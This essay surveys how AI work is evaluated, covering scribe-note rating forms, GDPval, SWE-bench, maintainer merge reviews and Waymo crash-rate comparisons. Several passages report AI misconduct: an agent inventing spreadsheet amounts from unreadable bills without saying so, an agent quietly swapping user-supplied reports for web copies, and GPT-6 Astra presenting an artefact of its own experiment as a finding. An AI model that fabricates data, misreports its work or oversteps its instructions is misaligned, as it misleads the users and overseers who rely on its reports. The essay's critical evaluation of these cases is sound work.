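Adding an item to the form is easy, but one item has little effect on the total score. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (2026) used a ten-item version that includes "free from hallucination." Each item is rated from 0 to 5, so a note rated 0 on that item and 5 on the rest would still get 45 out of 50. The item's average was 3.5, and the averages for the other nine were all between 3.4 and 3.9. The notes may have been equally good in every respect, or raters may again have marked each item to match their general impression.

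A separate yes/no question avoids this dilution because a hospital can look at the answer on its own. However, a note with one harmless invention gets the same answer as a note with five dangerous ones. The question also works only if reviewers share a definition of invention, which Suki's reviewers did not.

The hallucination item can also be unfair to AI systems. *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System* (2026) automatically gave doctors' corrected notes 5 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination, then used three language models to score the other notes against them. A true detail that the doctor had left out could therefore look invented. Palm and colleagues' 20% is a good reason not to assume that doctors' notes are free of invented content.

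In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), Croxford, Gao and colleagues, including Peter Stetson, rebuilt the form for AI-written summaries. The new form, PDSQI-9, drops "up-to-date" and "internally consistent" and adds items for stigmatizing language and for citations that link each fact to the original record. Reviewers can follow these links instead of searching a long chart. Invented facts still have no item of their own and come under accuracy.

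To test the form, the researchers had three models summarize real patients' notes and told them to plant errors in some summaries. Seven trained doctors made 779 evaluations. Their scores clearly separated the best summaries from the worst, but this was an easy test because GPT-4o wrote the best ones with good instructions, while two weaker models wrote the worst ones after being told to do badly.

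The reported reliability is 0.867 overall and 0.791 for accuracy. These figures describe the *average* of five raters, and few hospitals will have five doctors read every summary. If *R* is the reliability of an average over *k* raters, the usual formula for a single rater is

*R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*)

For accuracy, this gives a single-rater reliability of 0.791 / (5 − 4 × 0.791), or about 0.43. Croxford and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance, of 0.575 overall and 0.394 for accuracy. The accuracy value is much closer to 0.43 than to 0.791, so even after training, one doctor's accuracy mark is weak evidence. The researchers designed the form for summaries of several existing notes, so a hospital that used it for notes drafted from a conversation would need to validate it again.

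In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 doctors at a Californian health system used an AI scribe and assessed 356 of its drafts from their own visits. They answered yes/no questions about whether each draft omitted something, invented something, wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation, or showed bias, and they rated the potential harm of any problem from 0 to 5. The survey took a median of 38 seconds to complete.

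The doctors found omissions in 18% of drafts and inventions in 11.5%. They rated nine inventions and seven omissions as serious (4 or 5), whereas Draper and colleagues had found three times as many severe omissions as severe inventions. Much of the difference may be due to method, because Draper and colleagues had a transcript to check, while these doctors relied on memory, usually a few hours after the visit. A doctor who has forgotten that the patient mentioned weight loss won't notice that the draft omits it, but may well notice a drug that nobody discussed.

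Taylor and colleagues also combined the answers into a quality score, another total that can hide severity. Each of the four kinds of problem contributes 1 − 0.2 × severity, and the score is the sum, with a maximum of 4. A draft with one invention of the worst severity and no other problem gets 3 out of 4. So does a draft with an omission of severity 3 and a misattribution of severity 2. It is more informative to count the drafts with at least one serious error, which were 19 of the 356 assessed, or 5.3%. If those 356 were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts in the pilot also contained a serious error. Doctors were supposed to correct the drafts, but in a sample of 960 notes they had left 15% unedited.

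This survey has no published figures for agreement between raters because only the treating doctor assessed each draft. Draper and colleagues reduced the effect of individual judgement by averaging four doctors' severity ratings, but this is expensive. They acknowledge that reviewing every error by hand may be impractical in routine use and suggest checking samples instead.

Replacing general items with specific ones can also help. In *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* (Camathias, Papp and colleagues, 2026), three orthopaedic specialists rated histories of 20 young patients with knee problems. Their form had items for the order of events, the location of symptoms and the description of the accident, and they listened to the recording before rating. On a six-point scale, a surgeon's summaries and ChatGPT's both scored 4.7 for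 writing style, but for the accident description the surgeon's scored 5.6 and ChatGPT's 4.7. Agreement between the specialists was moderate, at 0.64, but all three favoured the surgeon's summaries overall.

That surgeon had more than 25 years' experience, had treated the patients and was the study's lead author, so the result is weak evidence about an average doctor. Specific items make a rater check particular facts, but this form would be useless for notes on a patient with a rash, so each specialty would need its own form, validated separately.

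The general form is still in use. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, published in November 2026, reports that an AI scribe's notes averaged 4.3 out of 5 on an eight-item version of the form that has no separate item for invented content.

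## Comparisons of finished work by expert preference, software tests and merge decisions

A rating form works only if its makers can list what makes work good, and most professional work has no agreed list. Researchers can instead show an expert two pieces of finished work and ask which is better. Palm and colleagues did this alongside their form, and their reviewers preferred the AI scribe's clinical notes overall, even though they flagged invented content in more of those notes than in the others. OpenAI has applied the same method to a much wider range of jobs.

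### How GDPval compares models with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of office work. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and estate agents, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, report or set of slides. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

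To score a model, the researchers give an expert in the occupation the request, the files and two unlabelled products, one from the model and one from another professional. The expert picks the better one or declares a tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average, and the researchers grade only 220 of the tasks this way. With three attempts at each task and three judges for each attempt, a model's win rate is an average over 1,980 comparisons, so it doesn't show how often all three attempts at a task succeed.

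The judging was only partly blind. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so some judges may have guessed which work came from a model.

Judges also often disagreed. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement, compared with 50% if they had picked winners at random. This noise has little effect on an average of nearly 2,000 comparisons.

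When OpenAI published the benchmark, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to the Epoch AI review *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). The aggregator site *LLM Benchmark Watch* lists 84.9% for the later GPT-5.5. That seems to be the latest score from OpenAI's leading models, because OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). Artificial Analysis runs its own version on newer models, but when Brand and Burnham described it in February, an AI judge compared the models only with one another, so the results couldn't show how they compare with professionals.

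The gap between two models can depend on how ties are counted. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%. The Pro model leads by ten points on wins alone and by three if ties count as wins. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark shows wins alone by default. Brand and Burnham prefer to include ties because some professionals' work leaves little room for improvement. An employer who wants the same quality for less money would also count a tie as a success.

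### Why models lost

Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons for preferring the professional's work. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to provide promised files or use the reference data. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly because of formatting. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

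Formatting had a measurable effect on the score. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. When the researchers used a longer prompt that told the model to turn its pages into images and inspect them, the squares disappeared and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt also told the model to check its work for correctness, so better layout may not explain the whole gain. A client who cares mainly about the figures in a report would still want to know how much of a win rate comes from the report's appearance.

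A loss can result from anything from a dull layout to dangerous advice, so the researchers asked a second group of experts to rate how bad GPT-5's losing work was. The two middle figures in the table come from subtracting published figures.

| Second expert's verdict on GPT-5's losing work | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| The model's work was in fact better | 23% |
| Acceptable, but the professional's was stronger | 48% |
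| Bad and unfit for use | 26% |
| Catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong | 3% |

Catastrophic products include a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation to commit fraud and an insult to a customer. GPT-5 failed to win about 61% of its comparisons, so at most about 1.8% of all its products both lost and were judged catastrophic.

This result is more informative than the win rate, but it is incomplete. The experts rated only work that had lost, so if a judge preferred GPT-5's report without noticing a dangerous error in it, nobody looked at that report again. Patwardhan and colleagues also report no severity ratings for the professionals' work. Professionals give wrong diagnoses and bad legal advice too, and without knowing how often, readers can't tell whether 3% of losses is high or low.

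### A high win rate with a higher expected loss

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how much time a professional could save by trying a model first, checking the result, and doing the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. If *M* is the model's working time, *R* the time needed to review its product, *H* the professional's own time and *w* the win rate, the expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

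For GPT-5, *M* was about 4.5 minutes, *R* 109 minutes, *H* 404 minutes and *w* 39%. The total is about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%, although the model was 90 times as fast as the professional. With a win rate of 74% and the same times, the total would be about 219 minutes, so better models should save much more.

The estimate disadvantages models by leaving out the time a supervisor would often spend reviewing the professional's work, but it favors them by assuming that the reviewer will spot every product that needs redoing. The researchers acknowledge that it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

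That omission can reverse the conclusion. Suppose an AI system and a professional each write 1,000 reports, and judges prefer the AI system's report in 74% of pairs, with no ties. Suppose also that the weaker report in each pair costs the client $100 in lost quality, and a catastrophic one costs $20,000. If 3% of the AI system's losing reports are catastrophic, as with GPT-5, and none of the professional's are, the costs are as follows.

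| | Professional | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that lost the comparison | 740 | 260 |
| Catastrophic reports among them | 0 | 8 |
| Cost of ordinary faults | $74,000 | $25,200 |
| Cost of catastrophic errors | $0 | $160,000 |
| Expected loss per report | $74 | $185 |

The AI system wins almost three out of four comparisons, but its faults cost the client two and a half times as much. The errors responsible barely affect the win rate. If the developer removed four of the eight catastrophic errors and those four reports then won, the win rate would rise from 74% to 74.4%, while the expected loss would fall from $185 to $105.

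The result depends on the assumed costs, as any severity-weighted result does. If a catastrophic report cost less than $6,100, the AI system would be the better choice. The result also depends on how many of the professional's 740 losing reports were catastrophic, a figure that is missing. If six were, the professional's expected loss would be $193, slightly more than the AI system's.

### Self-contained tasks and whole jobs

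Even if judges never missed an error, GDPval would only measure performance on tasks that somebody has already defined. Each request contains the information the model needs or specifies what to look up, and the model gets one attempt and cannot ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting the prompts to an average of 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. New employees also struggle with vague requests, but they can ask a colleague for the missing details.

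Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks in February 2026. They expect AI systems that improve on these benchmarks to become more useful in practice, but they conclude that high scores would not mean AI systems could take over whole digital professions. They expect people to spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as has already happened in programming.

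Brand and Burnham also found smaller problems. More than half of the GDPval tasks rely on web research, and about 5% are set at a time that has now passed. One task asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened. Little is known about how the judges made their choices, and Brand and Burnham could not establish whether anyone encouraged them to think like paying customers rather than judge by superficial features.

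One of the other two benchmarks, the Remote Labor Index, uses 240 real projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, such as animating a product or rendering a flat's interior. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would consider the AI system's product at least as good as the freelancer's. In February the best score was 4%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 has since scored 15.8%, and that GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

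GPT-5.5 therefore matches or beats professionals in about 85% of comparisons on one benchmark and 6% on the other, although experts answer much the same question in both. The projects in the Remote Labor Index are longer and mostly require audio, video or 3D design, which models handle less well than text. Brand and Burnham suspected that poorly chosen software had also held models back in early tests. Neither figure is a general measure of how AI systems compare with professionals.

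Some researchers instead judge AI systems' work against a fixed standard. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI staff regularly do, and marked the results as they would mark an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. The researchers count this as failure because a manager would have sent back every one of those products. They had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Removing it was a sensible way to look for remaining weaknesses, but it left a success out of the average.

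In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Someone who read only the write-up could have mistaken this for a real result, because the evidence against it was in the experiment's settings.

### Recordings of how the work was done

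Such errors are easier to find with a record of the work. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded people and AI agents doing the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired three freelancers and ran four agents for each task, which gave 48 human recordings and 64 agent recordings. The human recordings contained mouse and keyboard actions with screenshots. A program then grouped the actions into steps, such as "clean the data", so that the researchers could compare how people and agents worked.

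On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time than the freelancers. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. The two agents with known costs averaged $0.94 and $2.39, which is 96.2% and 90.4% less. These costs exclude any time people spent checking the work, and the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. Counting outputs would have made the agents look excellent, because most of them continued to the end of a task whether or not they had done it properly.

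One task was to copy the amounts from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. The agent could not read the images, so it made up plausible amounts and delivered a complete spreadsheet, without mentioning the fabrication in its reasoning. In another case, a user supplied companies' annual reports for a written analysis. The agent had trouble extracting figures from the files and, without being asked, searched the web for other copies and used those.

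A grader who saw only the spreadsheet would probably have accepted it, because the invented amounts don't look wrong. GDPval's judges also have the reference files, and a judge who compared the amounts with the bills would have caught the invention, as would a program that checked them against the correct amounts. But a busy judge might not compare every figure, since people tend to check fluent, tidy work less carefully.

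The swapped reports are harder to catch. If the web copies were identical to the user's files, the analysis would be correct and a grader would find no fault with it. The same substitution would cause harm on another occasion, when the user's files are private or differ from the public version. If a downloaded report covered the wrong year, a grader who checked the figures would find the discrepancy but not its cause. Only the record of the agent's actions shows that it used different files.

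Even a record of an agent's work can mislead if another program summarises it. In a case of invented receipts, the automatic summary described the step as extracting data from "5 receipts just viewed", which repeated the instruction instead of reporting what the agent had done. People and agents also appeared to work in much the same way, with 83% of their steps matching. A manager who read only the list of steps could easily have concluded that the agents were doing the job properly.

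The agents are now old. They included the 2025 versions of ChatGPT Agent and Manus, and an open-source agent running on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Current models read scanned documents much better, so they should be less likely to invent the contents of a bill. Even the old agent went through the bills one by one and got the amounts right when the researchers showed it how a person had done the task. The episode with GPT-6 Astra suggests that newer agents can still misreport how they got a result, although in that case the model seems to have misinterpreted its own experiment rather than invented data.

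Recording human workers could expose similar behaviour. A freelancer can copy an old report or guess a figure near a deadline, and a client who sees only the finished product would find this just as hard to notice.

### Tests written for human patches

Software seems to offer a more objective check, because a program can test whether code works. When developers fix a problem, they submit a patch (a set of changes to the code), usually with tests showing that the fix works. Researchers have reused these tests to grade AI systems.

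SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix, then writes a patch without seeing the tests. The patch passes if it satisfies the tests for the fix and doesn't break anything that worked before. In 2024 OpenAI hired engineers to remove faulty problems and published the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

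OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first being that many tests reject correct patches. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. One problem's tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the human developer chose but the problem description never mentions, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another problem, the human patch fixed three faults and the tests check for all three, but the description mentions only one.

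These tests served their original purpose well enough because the same developer chose the name "get_annotation" and wrote the tests that use it. In an open-source project, a newcomer whose patch used another name could discuss it with the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. The benchmark uses the same tests but doesn't allow that discussion.

OpenAI's second reason was that the models had been trained on some of the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and the three models OpenAI tested (its own, Anthropic's and Google's) could all reproduce details of certain problems or the human-written fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of these, its reasoning included a required detail recalled from the project's release notes. A person who had read the release notes would have the same advantage,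 but few job applicants have read the answers to hundreds of test problems.

Faulty tests make models look worse than they are, and remembered answers make them look better, so the size of the total error is unclear. The number of faulty problems is also in dispute. 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, which is already 16% of the full set of 500, but Epoch AI was confident that between 5% and 10% were flawed. This was partly because maintainers had accepted all the original fixes, which doesn't show that a different good fix would pass the tests.

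OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some task descriptions leave out requirements, some tests are too strict, and others are so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones.

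### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

Maintainers may reject a patch that passes the tests because its code is hard to follow, ignores the project's conventions or causes trouble elsewhere. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with maintainers' judgements in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a request to merge a patch into a project's code.

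Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68% of them this time.

Maintainers' decisions vary with the person and the time, so they may reject an AI-written patch for reasons that have little to do with its quality. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate for human-written patches. A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

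After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still an average of 24 percentage points below their test scores. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the original problem, and the tests missed these faults even though a user of the software would notice them.

METR's published error margins leave out the uncertainty in the adjustment. With only 47 human patches, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%. The model with 34% of its patches accepted would then have an adjusted score between 42% and 62%. The gap would shrink or grow accordingly, but it would probably not disappear.

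METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. But the review was lenient in one respect, because METR asked maintainers to ignore the lack of new tests, which they would normally expect with a patch. The models tested are also now more than a year old.

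In METR's study, maintainers reviewed AI-written patches that the tests had rejected for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one of the problems. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in most of the problems it examined. These results are compatible because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests would be concentrated. METR's sample was also small and came from only three projects.

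Some newer benchmarks grade code by the standards of the people who maintain the project. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, which sells AI coding tools, describes a benchmark designed to test whether a maintainer would merge the code. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each patch has to pass hidden tests and meet a maintainer's written list of requirements, which includes clean style and following the project's conventions.

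Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had the best score on it among the models compared, 49.1%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% when OpenAI stopped using that benchmark, but the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much stricter maintainers are than tests, because the tasks differ in difficulty too. A list of requirements also only approximates a maintainer's decision. METR's 68% suggests that even good human patches might score well below 100% on such a benchmark, so the 49.1% would be easier to interpret alongside a score for experienced developers.

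### Counting pull requests and releases

Companies seldom have maintainers grade every change, and often count output instead. The number of pull requests per developer is an old and much criticised measure, because one change may correct a spelling mistake while another replaces a payment system. AI tools worsen the problem by making small changes very easy to produce.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This is evidence that some metrics built for human workers remain valid when developers use AI. If the developers had doubled their output by submitting careless AI-written code, the firm would probably have reverted a larger share of it. The pull request count and the revert rate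 together are a better measure than either alone, since a developer could raise the count by lowering quality, or keep the revert rate low by submitting very little.

The revert rate also has limits. If a firm reverts 2% of changes and the number of changes doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 a month, it has 40 faulty changes to undo instead of 20, although the rate is the same. The rate also excludes faults that nobody has noticed and bad changes that developers repair with another change, as they often do. Since the firm had made the number of pull requests a target, some developers may have split their work into smaller pieces, which would raise the count without adding anything useful. These objections also apply to people who work without AI, so they are reasons for caution about the metric in general.

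A measure closer to the finished product shows a smaller gain. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (described by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). With a 180% increase, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may have made releases better without making them more frequent. Testing, design and decisions about what to build may also take as long as before, in which case faster coding would leave more work waiting at those stages.

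Both studies measured people who used AI tools, not agents working alone. A developer who submits AI-written code can read it first, discard a bad attempt and answer a reviewer's questions. The steady revert rate may depend on these steps. A firm that lets agents submit changes on their own would need to record the agents' revert rate separately from the developers'.

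## Driving records, licence tests and crash rates

AI systems have a longer operating record in driving than in most other work they do. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities. Regulators and insurers already judge human drivers by a licence test before they start driving and by their record of crashes and tickets afterwards.

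### What a driving test samples

An American driving test usually assesses a candidate's eyesight, knowledge of traffic law and practical skill. Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, explain that driving depends on all three and that people differ in each.

No American state tested whether a candidate could recognise a downed power line or a flooded road, and they write that this is presumably because everyone can. Examiners also don't check whether a candidate recognises a pedestrian in a chicken costume as a person. Such checks would waste time with human candidates, like the exam items that test developers drop because everybody passes them.

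Licence applicants must also meet a minimum age, which is crude evidence of a maturity that the test doesn't measure. Other people expect a driver to notice when something is wrong, pull over safely after a breakdown and improvise when a police officer waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road.

Sivak and Schoettle concluded that self-driving cars should take a test too, partly because each manufacturer's sensors, maps and software differ, so the cars vary in ability as people do. Some of their evidence is now out of date, such as the example of a Google car that kept circling the first roundabout it met. But they also asked whether a car should pass by obeying the law or by driving as people do, and that is still hard to answer. Human drivers often exceed the speed limit by a few miles per hour, and a car that joins a fast highway at exactly the limit can be a hazard.

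Sivak and Schoettle also considered graduated licensing, in which young drivers start under supervision, move to a restricted licence and then earn a full one. They argue that its premise, that easy driving prepares people for harder driving, fails for a self-driving car, because a thousand hours in daylight won't give it sensors that work in the dark. They may overstate the difference between people and cars, since software that learns from daytime recordings of pedestrians could also improve at night, but experience cannot replace a missing sensor. They would still allow a restricted licence for a manufacturer that chose to keep its cars off the road at night or in snow until it had better equipment.

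### Proposals for licensing machines

The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government, developed the idea of restricted licences further. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) propose that an authority should license a system only for stated missions in stated conditions. For each important property, such as not hitting obstacles, the developer would make a claim, supply evidence and explain how the evidence supports the claim. A reconnaissance drone might first get a licence for light winds over flat ground, then separate ones for strong winds or for obstacles, and only later one for both together. Systems that keep learning would need periodic recertification.

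Tate and colleagues note that a human driver's licence may depend on the applicant's age, driving course and previous record, and that a machine does not provide any of these by passing the road test.

Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, proposed a national driving test for these vehicles in October 2024. According to Transport Topics' *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles*, it would check whether a car can turn left across traffic without a green arrow, stop at a stop sign and yield to a small pedestrian. The US government relied on manufacturers to certify themselves and investigated only after serious incidents, whereas Europe and China already had some outside testing. Liu argued that the test would hinder only companies that weren't ready for large-scale use, because the others should pass easily.

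The strongest case for a licence test is that it is cheap and independent of the company behind the car, and that failing it is good evidence that the car should stay off the road. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust in autonomous systems better than technical checklists do.

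If a self-driving car passed a familiar licence test, people could trust it more than its abilities justify. Most people know roughly what a licence implies about a human driver, including abilities the test doesn't measure, and they may assume a licensed car has the same abilities.

Experience with aircraft gives some support to this worry. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* explains that a US Navy commander who declares a pilot fully qualified is trusting that pilot's decisions in abnormal conditions. The study examined flight tests of an autonomous system doing one of a pilot's tasks. The system succeeded in controlled conditions but failed in conditions nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would use judgement. Huan Xu, the engineer who supervised the work, argues that certification must move away from written tests and supervised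 hours and include atypical conditions.

Engineers have also tried to get more information out of a short test. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* describes a method that runs a system through 118 selected situations of 15 seconds each and converts the passes and failures into an estimated accident rate. The test takes about half an hour of driving instead of billions of miles. The estimate depends on which situations are selected, and it cannot account for hazards missing from the pool they are drawn from.

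Liu acknowledged that no test could prevent all crashes. A licence test is a reasonable way to reject bad systems, but a pass is weak evidence about anything the examiner didn't test.

### How researchers build a human benchmark

A crash rate avoids much of this problem because it covers whatever happens on the road, including situations no examiner thought of. It is the number of crashes divided by miles driven, but getting comparable figures for people and machines takes several steps.

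A comparison of crash rates must first count the same events for driverless cars and human drivers. Until a rule change in 2025, American companies had to report it when a driverless car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. People usually have to tell the police about a crash only if it causes injury or damage above a threshold, often $1,000. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, estimates in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that drivers fail to report around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries.

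Analysts can correct for unreported crashes. If people report only 68% of injury crashes to the police, dividing the police figure by 0.68 gives an estimate of the true number. This raises the human crash rate by 47%, which makes the machine look better by comparison. The 68% is a national estimate, though, and may not fit every city.

Crash rates also depend on whether analysts count crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo gives the example of two people who each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Compared with the first figure, a driverless car that crashed once in 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as the human drivers, although it crashed no more often than either of them. Analysts should therefore use crashed vehicles per mile for both human drivers and driverless cars.

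Finally, the taxis and the human drivers have to be compared on similar driving. Waymo's benchmark uses police records and mileage from the counties where its taxis operate, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most. It can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison could unfairly favour either the taxis or the human drivers, depending on when the taxis operate.

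### Waymo's crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent peer-reviewed version of Waymo's own comparison and covers 56.7 million miles. Among its 11 crash types, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published reductions, and the intervals use the standard formula for counts and treat the human benchmark as exact.

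| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

These reductions are too large to be due to chance. They also do not depend on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, and the airbag and serious-injury figures do not use the correction.

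IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be between about 59% and 75%. The study may understate the reduction because it counts all the Waymo crashes that should be reported to the police, but only the human crashes that actually were.

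The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though this was based on few crashes. Streetsblog NYC (2026) suggests that San Francisco's figure may reflect inconsistent police reporting. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, but that figure covers a different outcome over a longer period.

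Some of automated cars' apparent advantage in injuries arises because they sometimes drive empty. A driverless car on its way to a passenger contains nobody who could get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of several companies' automated cars with police-reported human ones. Someone was injured in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the automated cars' more serious crashes. The automated figure was 44% when the car was carrying a passenger, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its reduction in airbag deployments is about as large as its reduction in injuries, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

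Driverless cars also crash in different ways. Jang found proportionally fewer single-vehicle crashes and fewer collisions while turning across another vehicle's path. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal.

These analyses depend partly on the companies' own accounts. Jang used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from these accounts. In 26 cases the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven, apparently because the company's framing influenced the model's answer. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies'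 crash rates.

The human benchmark is also disputed. It is an average that includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while looking at their phones, and Streetsblog NYC argues that this sets too low a standard. A city replacing taxi drivers would want a comparison with sober professionals, but Waymo says that nobody publishes the mileage needed to make one. It does cite a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than a benchmark of recent car models.

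Crash rates are also harder to interpret when the driver is software, because the driver keeps changing. A person with 20 years of safe driving is still much the same driver, but Waymo's record pools many versions of its software and hardware. The company says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a reliable comparison. It uses a separate internal safety process to decide whether a new version is ready, and later checks that process against the crash record.

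### How many miles a fatal crash comparison needs

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference. If human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a round figure used for illustration, they would average 2.7 such crashes over 271.3 million miles. A driverless fleet that had none over that distance would still be an inconclusive result, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as the human drivers would have a 7% chance of matching it.

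The table uses the same assumed human rate and shows how far a fleet must drive to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a statistically significant difference.

| True fatal-crash rate of the fleet | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 80% below the human rate | about 730 million |
| 50% below | about 2.5 billion |
| 20% below | about 18 billion |

The safer a fleet is, the fewer miles it takes to show it. A slightly safer fleet would have been in about 144 fatal crashes by the time it had driven 18 billion miles, so nobody could complete this test before putting the cars on the road.

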